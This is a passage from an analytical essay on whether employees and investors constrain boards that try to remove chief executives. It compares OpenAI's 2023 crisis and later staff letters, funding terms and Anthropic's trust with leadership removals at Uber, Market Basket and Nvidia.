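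The researchers' version is more detailed, but they are defending themselves. OpenAI may have evidence that it cannot publish without revealing the information it says they mishandled. METR, the organisation best placed to judge part of Korbak's account, declined to comment to NPR. Without more evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished the researchers for supporting oversight.

Their colleagues' reaction is easier to compare with 2023. Forlini described a debate both inside OpenAI and on social media, and Wang called on employees to "take a stand". The three ended their letter with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the sentence staff had posted in support of Altman. OpenAI's employees are not known to have written a collective letter on behalf of the three.

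In November 2023, the signers of the staff letter complained about the process of Altman's dismissal and the lack of written evidence against him. Korbak made almost the same complaints about his own dismissal. If staff objected strongly to sudden, unexplained dismissals in general, some of them might have protested in October 2026 too. Their apparent silence counts against the handling reading, but only slightly, because companies dismiss employees fairly often and nobody thought OpenAI would collapse without these three.

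Some colleagues may have believed OpenAI. A research leader had assured staff in a memo that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", and that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. Others may have stayed silent out of fear, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, silence is a poor measure of opinion, but the three were not neutral about their own dismissal.

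### How the staff actions compare

| Action | OpenAI signers | Main risk to a signer |
|---|---|---|
| Staff letter, November 2023 | 747 current employees | Very little, while refusing could cost a colleague's goodwill or a manager's |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | 4 current employees, all anonymous, and 7 former ones | Retaliation at work, or a damaged career in a small industry |
| Court brief, April 2025 | 12 former employees | A fall in the value of OpenAI equity if Musk won |
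| *Not For Private Gain*, April 2025 | 9 former employees | A fall in the value of any OpenAI equity they still held |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | 394 employees | Very little, since OpenAI supported the effort |
| Letter by dismissed researchers, October 2026 | 3 former employees | A longer public dispute with OpenAI |

Current employees signed in large numbers twice, both times when signing was safe. When signing meant opposing management, only four current employees signed, and they did so anonymously. This pattern fits the pressure reading, but it would also fit if most staff did not care much about checks on Altman, because people who don't care won't take risks. The former employees show that some support for such checks is sincere, but people who leave a company over its direction are the most likely to criticise it.

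It may not matter much to a board whether employees are afraid or indifferent. If directors dismissed Altman tomorrow, they would need employees to support them openly within a day or two. Nothing since 2023 suggests that many would do so before they knew it was safe.

### Funding that depended on the restructuring

OpenAI's investors learned in 2023 that their contracts gave them no say over the board. They attached conditions to their next large investment. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and press reports said the investors could ask for their money back if the company did not complete its planned restructuring within two years.

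The next round had a tighter deadline. In March 2025 the Japanese technology group SoftBank led a $40 billion investment, and Goldman reported that OpenAI had to finish restructuring by the end of the year to receive all of it. According to other press reports, the total could otherwise fall to $20 billion. Gad Weiss described this kind of leverage from staged payments.

When OpenAI agreed to the October 2024 conditions, the nonprofit's board could still dismiss Altman. The plan OpenAI announced that December would have taken away that power. On the punishment reading, this looks like investors paying to remove a check on the CEO.

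But the restructuring would do two things that investors could value separately: replace capped claims on profit with ordinary shares, and end the nonprofit's control. After the attorneys general intervened, OpenAI kept the first change and largely gave up the second. SoftBank still paid in full. It evidently cared more about the shares than about who could dismiss the chief executive, although it may also have thought that no board would dare to do so after 2023. This is closest to the pressure reading's prediction that investors will follow expected returns and give little weight to governance.

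OpenAI's valuation reached $852 billion in March 2026. Nobody can tell from that figure whether investors have stopped worrying about the board, or whether they are delighted that it has left Altman alone. If investors thought there was a 2 per cent chance that the directors would dismiss Altman in the coming year, and that this would destroy 30 per cent of the company's value, the expected loss would be 0.6 per cent, or about $5 billion. The valuation had risen by $352 billion since the previous October, partly because of new investment, and a $5 billion discount for that risk would be impossible to pick out in an increase of that size.

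### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic is the strongest evidence that investors will fund a company with an independent check. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up to protect the company's mission, elects a majority of the board, and the trustees may not directly own Anthropic stock. Investors had all seen what happened when OpenAI directors with no equity dismissed the chief executive, but they still valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in February 2026.

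In October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that public shareholders would have almost no control. The trust would keep its power to elect most of the directors indefinitely, although the company could amend the arrangement. On nearly everything else, the seven co-founders would have 50.1 per cent of the vote through a single share held by their holding company. They would keep that control until at least five of the seven had been out of the holding company for 90 days.

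The trust can restrain the chief executive, because the directors it elects could vote to dismiss him. The founders' share restrains ordinary shareholders, who could not outvote the founders even if they all agreed. That share strengthens Amodei's position, since he is one of the seven founders.

An investor may therefore accept Anthropic's structure for reasons other than wanting a check on Amodei. She may like the founders' control because it lets them plan for the long term without fear of a takeover. She may doubt that the trust's directors would ever dismiss a founder, or expect the staff to reverse the decision if they did. Or she may want shares in a fast-growing company and accept whatever terms come with them. Investors have bought shares in Meta for years although Zuckerberg controls most of the votes, so buying shares in a company is not in itself evidence that an investor supports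 checks on its CEO.

Still, Anthropic's funding rules out the strongest version of the punishment reading, in which investors avoid any company whose chief executive an independent board could dismiss. It also counts against the accountability reading, in which investors will accept a check only if they can replace the people who exercise it. Public shareholders would have very little power to do that under Anthropic's plan.

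A better test would be whether investors pay less for a company because it has such a trust, but this is hard to measure because there is no company identical to Anthropic except for the trust. Nobody has tried to use the trust's directors to remove Amodei either. Investors also seemed to accept OpenAI's structure until its board used it to fire Altman.

### What employees would lose in another crisis

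Share sales have changed the finances of many OpenAI employees since 2023. Investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock in the tender offer that Altman's removal put at risk. In October 2025, according to press reports, current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation.

Suppose an OpenAI engineer had earned $1 million of equity by November 2023, at the $86 billion valuation, and sold none until October 2025. Ignoring tax, dilution and anything she earned later, her stake would then have been worth about $5.8 million. If she sold half for $2.9 million, the half she kept would have been worth about $5 million by March 2026.

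| | November 2023 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from share sales | None | $2.9 million |
| OpenAI equity | $1 million | $5 million |
| Loss if OpenAI's valuation halves | $0.5 million, or 50 per cent of the total | $2.5 million, or about 32 per cent |
| Left if OpenAI collapses | None | $2.9 million |

If another crisis halved the company's value, she would lose five times as many dollars as she would have in 2023, but a smaller share of her wealth. Most people care a good deal about that share, because losing all of one's wealth is much worse than losing part of it. The financial pressure on her to join a revolt has therefore probably fallen.

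The 2025 sale was reportedly open only to people who had held their shares for at least two years, which excluded employees who joined in 2024. Unless they have been able to sell since, they depend on OpenAI's valuation as heavily as their colleagues did in 2023, and at a much higher share price. A stock market listing, which OpenAI may attempt in 2027, would also give employees a date when they expected to be able to sell. If directors dismissed Altman a few weeks before the listing, they would repeat one of the worst features of the 2023 dismissal's timing, which was that it came shortly before a planned employee share sale.

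Savings also make it easier to quit. The staff's threat to resign in 2023 was partly a bluff, but the engineer in the example could leave and live on her savings for years. She would have less reason to sign a letter out of fear for her money, and if she did sign one, the directors should take her threat more seriously.

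## How staff and investors responded when other companies lost their leaders

OpenAI's employees and investors wanted the same thing in November 2023, so the crisis alone cannot show whose opposition mattered more. Cases at other companies help separate the influence of each group. Uber's investors forced out a chief executive whom some employees wanted back. The supermarket chain Market Basket removed the same popular leader twice, with opposite results.

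### Uber, 2017

Travis Kalanick co-founded the ride-hailing company Uber and was its chief executive until June 2017. By then the case against him was widely known. In February Susan Fowler, a former engineer, had published an account of sexual harassment at Uber and of managers who did nothing about it. Uber hired Eric Holder, a former US attorney general, to examine its culture. Holder's recommendations included giving some of Kalanick's responsibilities to other people. Kalanick went on leave on 13 June, the day Uber released them.

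A week later five large investors, led by the venture firm Benchmark, sent Kalanick a letter demanding that he resign, and he did so that day. The New York Times reported that the five held about 40 per cent of the votes, and Kalanick and his allies had enough high-vote shares to resist. But Uber had lost nearly $3 billion the year before and expected to need more capital. A public fight with his largest backers would have hurt him badly even if he had won.

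More than 1,000 Uber employees then signed a petition asking the board to bring Kalanick back in an operating role. Uber had at least 12,000 employees, so fewer than a tenth signed, compared with about 97 per cent at OpenAI. The petition is probably a better measure of personal loyalty than the OpenAI staff letter, because no other company had offered to hire Uber's staff as a group and no imminent share sale depended on Kalanick's return.

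The board ignored the petition and in August hired Dara Khosrowshahi, who had run the travel company Expedia. In January 2018 a group led by SoftBank bought shares from existing holders at a price that valued Uber at about $48 billion, roughly 30 per cent less than before. The drop was a serious paper loss for employees, though months of scandal had probably caused much of it. Employees did not revolt, and Kalanick never returned as chief executive.

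Uber's investors themselves acted as a check on its chief executive. They removed a founder who, with his allies, could have outvoted them, because they thought he was damaging their investment. But Uber's problems had been public for months, so the case cannot show whether the removal lasted because investors supported it or because the reasons were well known.

### Market Basket, 2014 and 2025

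Market Basket is a family-owned supermarket chain in New England. Two branches of the Demoulas family had fought over it in court for decades. Arthur T. Demoulas ran the company, but shareholders allied with his cousin, Arthur S. Demoulas, owned 50.5 per cent of it. In June 2014 the board they controlled dismissed Arthur T. and replaced him with two executives from outside the company.

The chain had about 25,000 employees and no union. Warehouse workers and drivers stopped deliveries, and the shelves emptied. Customers boycotted the stores and taped competitors' receipts to the windows. In July the company fired eight of the organisers, which made the protests larger.

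These employees took much bigger risks than the signers of OpenAI's staff letter. They actually stopped work, and many part-time staff lost their hours when sales collapsed. They also had money at stake, because Arthur T. was known for generous bonuses and profit-sharing, and employees feared that his cousin's side would take cash out of the business or sell it.

The dispute ended after nine weeks, when Arthur T., the dismissed chief executive, and his sisters agreed to buy the other side's shares for more than $1.5 billion. The protest had reduced the company's value every day, which gave the majority owners a strong reason to sell. It worked because his family was able and willing to buy. Without a buyer, the owners might have waited for the staff to run out of money.

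The purchase left Arthur T. with about 28 per cent of the company and his three sisters with about 60 per cent. By 2025 the sisters supported a board that was in dispute with him. On 28 May the directors put him, two of his children and several executives on paid leave and hired a law firm to investigate. They accused him of resisting their oversight, keeping budgets from them, planning for his children to succeed him without the board's agreement, and preparing another work stoppage. His side rejected the accusations and called the board's actions a hostile takeover. After mediation failed, the directors dismissed him on 9 September.

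Market Basket's staff did not repeat their 2014 revolt when the board dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas again. Some employees and customers protested, but most of the 30,000 or so employees kept working, and the stores stayed open and stocked. The board asked the Delaware Court of Chancery to confirm that the dismissal was valid. Demoulas had not regained his job by the end of 2025.

The two removals involved the same chief executive, the same company and many of the same workers, which makes the comparison unusually useful. Several things had changed, however:

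- In 2014 the shareholders were almost evenly split, and one side could buy out the other. In 2025 the majority supported the board.
- The directors gave detailed reasons in 2025, and more than three months passed between the suspension and the dismissal.
- Insiders ran the company after the 2025 suspension, and the board promised to keep the bonuses and profit-sharing.
- In July 2025 the company dismissed two of the executives who had helped to lead the earlier protest.

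The second and third changes support the handling reading. The directors began with leave and an investigation, as OpenAI's board could have done, and dismissed a successful, well-liked leader without losing the staff. But the fourth change suggests that fear, or a lack of organisers, kept some people quiet. The first change would probably have made the removal harder to reverse even if the directors had handled it badly, because Arthur T. could not buy control from his sisters, who did not want to sell.

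### Nvidia, November 2026

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that AI companies use to train their models, and ran it for 33 years. In early November 2026 he admitted an affair with Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to him. *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026) reports that US intelligence believed she had targeted him as part of a Chinese spying campaign. Jensen Huang disputes that she was a Chinese asset. The board opened an investigation, and he resigned on 12 November after further reports about his conduct.

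Nvidia's directors therefore did not formally dismiss Huang. They came closest to checking his power on 17 November, when Harvey Jones, the chairman, told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him and would choose a permanent successor (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chairman says board does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026). Huang said the same day that he would be "honored" to return (Bond and Ruwitch, *Nvidia board says it does not intend to reinstate Jensen Huang*, 2026). On the evening of Sunday 22 November, the board voted unanimously to take him back.

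#### What the staff did

The best account of staff opinion is a WIRED report that Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) quotes at length. Before Huang resigned, a longtime engineer used an internal suggestion box to urge the board to consider how employees felt before it acted. The post drew more than 1,600 comments, several asking the directors to bring Huang back. About two dozen employees posted support for him on LinkedIn within hours of his departure, and WIRED found no posts from employees who supported his resignation.

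Unlike OpenAI's staff letter, the engineer's post asked the board to share the findings of its investigation and then formally ask employees whether Huang should continue. Many employees had expected the inquiry to finish before anything major happened, and were upset that Huang left just as it began. They appear to have accepted that the board could investigate a chief executive they admired.

An open letter to the board attracted far more names, with over 150,000 signatures by 15 November. Its organisers said more than 7,500 came from current employees, though Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia’s board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) notes that nobody could verify them. Nvidia had about 36,000 employees in early 2025 and has grown since, so even if every claimed signature was real, only about a fifth of the staff had signed. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen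 Huang as Nvidia CEO* reported that not all employees wanted Huang back.

Borja (2026) reports in *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated* that one employee warned Nvidia's board in an internal letter that "irreplaceable talent" might leave. But WIRED described business as usual inside Nvidia that week, and no company is known to have offered to hire its staff as a group, as Microsoft did with OpenAI's.

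The timing also suggests that staff pressure was not decisive. The suggestion-box comments and most of the signatures came before 17 November, when Jones ruled out Huang's return, so whatever changed the directors' minds probably happened over the next five days.

#### What investors did

Two technology investors, Brad Gerstner of Altimeter Capital and Gavin Baker of Atreides Management, wrote to Nvidia's board within two days of Huang's resignation. They asked the board not to rush its search for a successor and to leave open the possibility of his return (EconoTimes' *Nvidia Investors Urge Deliberate CEO Search, Keep Huang Return Open* (2026)). Their request was much milder than the one the venture firms had made at OpenAI.

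The falling share price added to the pressure. *5 reasons Nvidia changed its mind about Jensen Huang* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Nvidia's market value fell more than $2.5 trillion below its peak as the scandal unfolded. AI shares were falling for other reasons that month, so Huang's troubles explain only part of the loss. Nvidia's shares then rose nearly 31 per cent on the day the company announced his return.

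That rise gives a rough idea of how much investors thought Huang was worth to the company. Let *L* be the fraction of Nvidia's value that they expected to lose without him, and *p* the chance that they gave to his return before the weekend. If nothing else changed, the price before the announcement was 1 − (1 − *p*)*L* of the price afterwards. A rise of 31 per cent means that this fraction was 1 ÷ 1.31, or about 0.76, so

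*L* = 0.24 ÷ (1 − *p*)

Investors were valuing Nvidia at about 24 per cent less without Huang if they had thought his return impossible, and about 47 per cent less if they had given it an even chance. Both estimates are probably too high, because investors also learned that weekend that the US government considered Huang no security risk and strongly supported the company.

*Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating embattled CEO* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) quotes Kathleen Day, a corporate governance specialist at Johns Hopkins, who thought it "crazy" to give in to pressure and bring back someone who had hurt the company's reputation. She said that the board's duty was to shareholders rather than the chief executive, and that shareholders should demand a new board. But judging by the share price, most shareholders were delighted. A board that serves shareholders may find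 it very hard to keep out a chief executive they value this highly, whatever he has done.

#### What the government did

President Donald Trump had no formal say over who ran Nvidia. Mollman's *Donald Trump’s Role in Jensen Huang’s Reinstatement Under Scrutiny* traces how his support for Huang's return grew. On 16 November, Trump said he "would not mind" it. By Friday 20 November he wanted Huang to apologise and go back, and on Sunday he publicly urged the board to reinstate Huang.

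He also joined that Sunday's board meeting by telephone. One source told Axios that Trump had pushed harder for the reinstatement than Huang himself had (Basu, 2026, *Nvidia's one-man board*). The next day Trump told CNBC that the board had "decided to do what we wanted them to do." He had an obvious reason to exaggerate his influence, but the company's statement supports part of his account. Nvidia said the directors had received input from "senior levels of the United States government" that made them confident Huang posed no national security risk.

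That assurance removed one of the strongest arguments against reinstating him, before the board's own investigation had finished. The government also had power over Nvidia that no shareholder had. It decides which chips the company may sell to China, and it was investigating Nvidia's business practices. There is no public evidence that Trump threatened the directors with either, but they would have known how much the company depended on his administration.

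Nvidia is a weak comparison for OpenAI because a president intervened on Huang's behalf, while no government intervened to save Altman's job in 2023. Nvidia's board was also under pressure from a falling share price and the difficulty of replacing a founder after three decades. Scribner reports that some people doubted whether Colette Kress, the finance chief who became interim chief executive, could match Huang's technical ability. The published accounts don't show whether the board would have given way to the market alone.

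#### What remained of the check

Huang regained his board seat immediately, whereas Altman waited 108 days for his. But Nvidia's directors kept their seats and strengthened some of the milder checks. A committee of independent directors is continuing the investigation with its own lawyers. A second committee, also made up only of independent directors, now oversees export controls and national security risks, and the company is looking for its first chief compliance officer.

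These measures could matter if the investigators find something serious. But the directors have already said they are satisfied with Huang's "candor", so an unfavourable report would require them to admit a mistake. OpenAI's outside review had a similar weakness, because the board had rehired Altman before the lawyers began.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who held the votes | Were the reasons public? | Could staff leave together? | Did staff wealth depend on the leader? | Did investors agree with the removal? | Outcome |
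|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2017 | Kalanick and his allies had enough to resist | Yes, mostly | No joint offer | They held equity, but he may have been reducing its value | The largest outside investors led it | Lasted |
| Market Basket, 2014 | Family shareholders, split 50.5 to 49.5 | Partly, through the family's lawsuits | No, but they could stop work | Partly, through bonuses and profit-sharing | Almost evenly divided | Reversed after nine weeks |
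| OpenAI, 2023 | Four of six directors, with no shareholders above them | No details | Yes, to Microsoft | Yes, through the tender offer | No | Reversed in five days |
| Market Basket, 2025 | Three sisters with about 60 per cent | Yes, though he disputed them | No joint offer | Less, because the board promised to keep the benefits | Yes, by a clear majority of shares | Still in force at the end of 2025 |
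| Nvidia, 2026 | Ten directors, whom public shareholders elect | The allegations were, but not the full reasons for his exit | No joint offer | Yes, for those with shares | Apparently not, judging by the share price | Reversed in 11 days |

Voting power is a poor predictor of who wins these disputes. Kalanick resigned even though he and his allies had enough votes to fight. OpenAI's directors lost despite having complete legal authority. Huang owned only about 3.5 per cent of Nvidia, according to *Jensen Huang Retains Nvidia Board Nomination Rights* (Smith, 2026), a report on a cryptocurrency news site, but he was back in less than two weeks.

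Some staff wanted the leader back in every case, but the removal lasted in two of them, so staff opposition alone is not enough to reverse a removal. The petition at Uber failed because employees kept working and investors were content. Staff acting without outside investors clearly succeeded only at Market Basket in 2014, and they still needed a wealthy family to buy out the majority.

Employees did not need a joint job offer to reverse a leader's removal either, since only OpenAI's staff had one. But the offer probably explains why OpenAI's board gave way so quickly. OpenAI's staff only had to convincingly threaten to move to Microsoft, whereas Market Basket's workers had to keep the shelves empty for weeks.

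Giving public reasons for a removal seems to help, but it was not enough to make the decision last at Nvidia. Staff and investors there knew about the allegations, and many still wanted Huang back. This is evidence against the simple view that people accept a removal once they understand it. The 2025 dismissal at Market Basket supports that view, so how a board handles a removal may matter most when the company's owners already support the board.

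The outcomes matched investors' attitudes most closely. Investors who held most of the capital not owned by the leader supported both removals that lasted. In the other three cases, investors were opposed or almost evenly divided. The punishment reading is therefore too broad if it means that investors dislike checks in general. Uber's investors were willing to remove a founder when they thought he was costing them money. Investors in Altman's and Huang's companies feared losing money if the chief executive stayed away.

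### How much five cases can show

A pattern in five cases can easily be a coincidence. There are ten ways to choose two cases out of five, so a factor present in two randomly chosen cases has a one in ten chance of matching the two lasting removals exactly. Anyone who tries five unrelated factors of this kind has a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of finding at least one perfect match. The explanation based on investors has some support beyond the pattern, because investors can supply or withhold money, but the table alone would not prove it.

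These cases are well known because they were dramatic, so they make reversals look more common than they are. When a board dismisses a chief executive and staff return to work, few people outside the company remember it a year later. OpenAI is also the only AI developer among these companies, since Nvidia sells chips to AI developers. A researcher can take knowledge of how to train a model to a competitor, while a supermarket worker cannot take a chain's warehouses.

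Studies of many companies avoid the bias towards famous cases. In *CEO Turnover and Relative Performance Evaluation* (2015), the economists Dirk Jenter and Fadi Kanaan examined 3,365 CEO changes between 1993 and 2009. They found that boards were significantly more likely to dismiss a CEO after bad performance across the industry, which the CEO could not have caused. A fall in industry performance from the 90th to the 10th percentile doubled the probability of a dismissal.

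Boards tend to dismiss chief executives when investors are already unhappy, even if the chief executive is not to blame. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, dismissed Altman when investors were about to buy shares at a valuation of $86 billion. Dismissals at other companies therefore include few close parallels and provide little evidence of how often one like his would last.

In *Why Are CEOs Rarely Fired?* (2010), another economist, Lucian Taylor, examined why boards seldom use this power. Boards in his data on large American companies dismissed about 2 per cent of chief executives a year. His model could match that rate only if the average board acted as if replacing the chief executive would cost shareholders at least $200 million. Taylor attributed most of that amount to entrenchment, meaning that directors were reluctant to act against the chief executive for reasons of their own, rather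 than to a real cost to shareholders.

At OpenAI and Nvidia, the threatened loss to investors was far larger than $200 million and at least partly real. That makes it harder for outsiders to judge a board that leaves a popular chief executive in place, because the directors may be protecting shareholders from a loss or avoiding an unpleasant fight.
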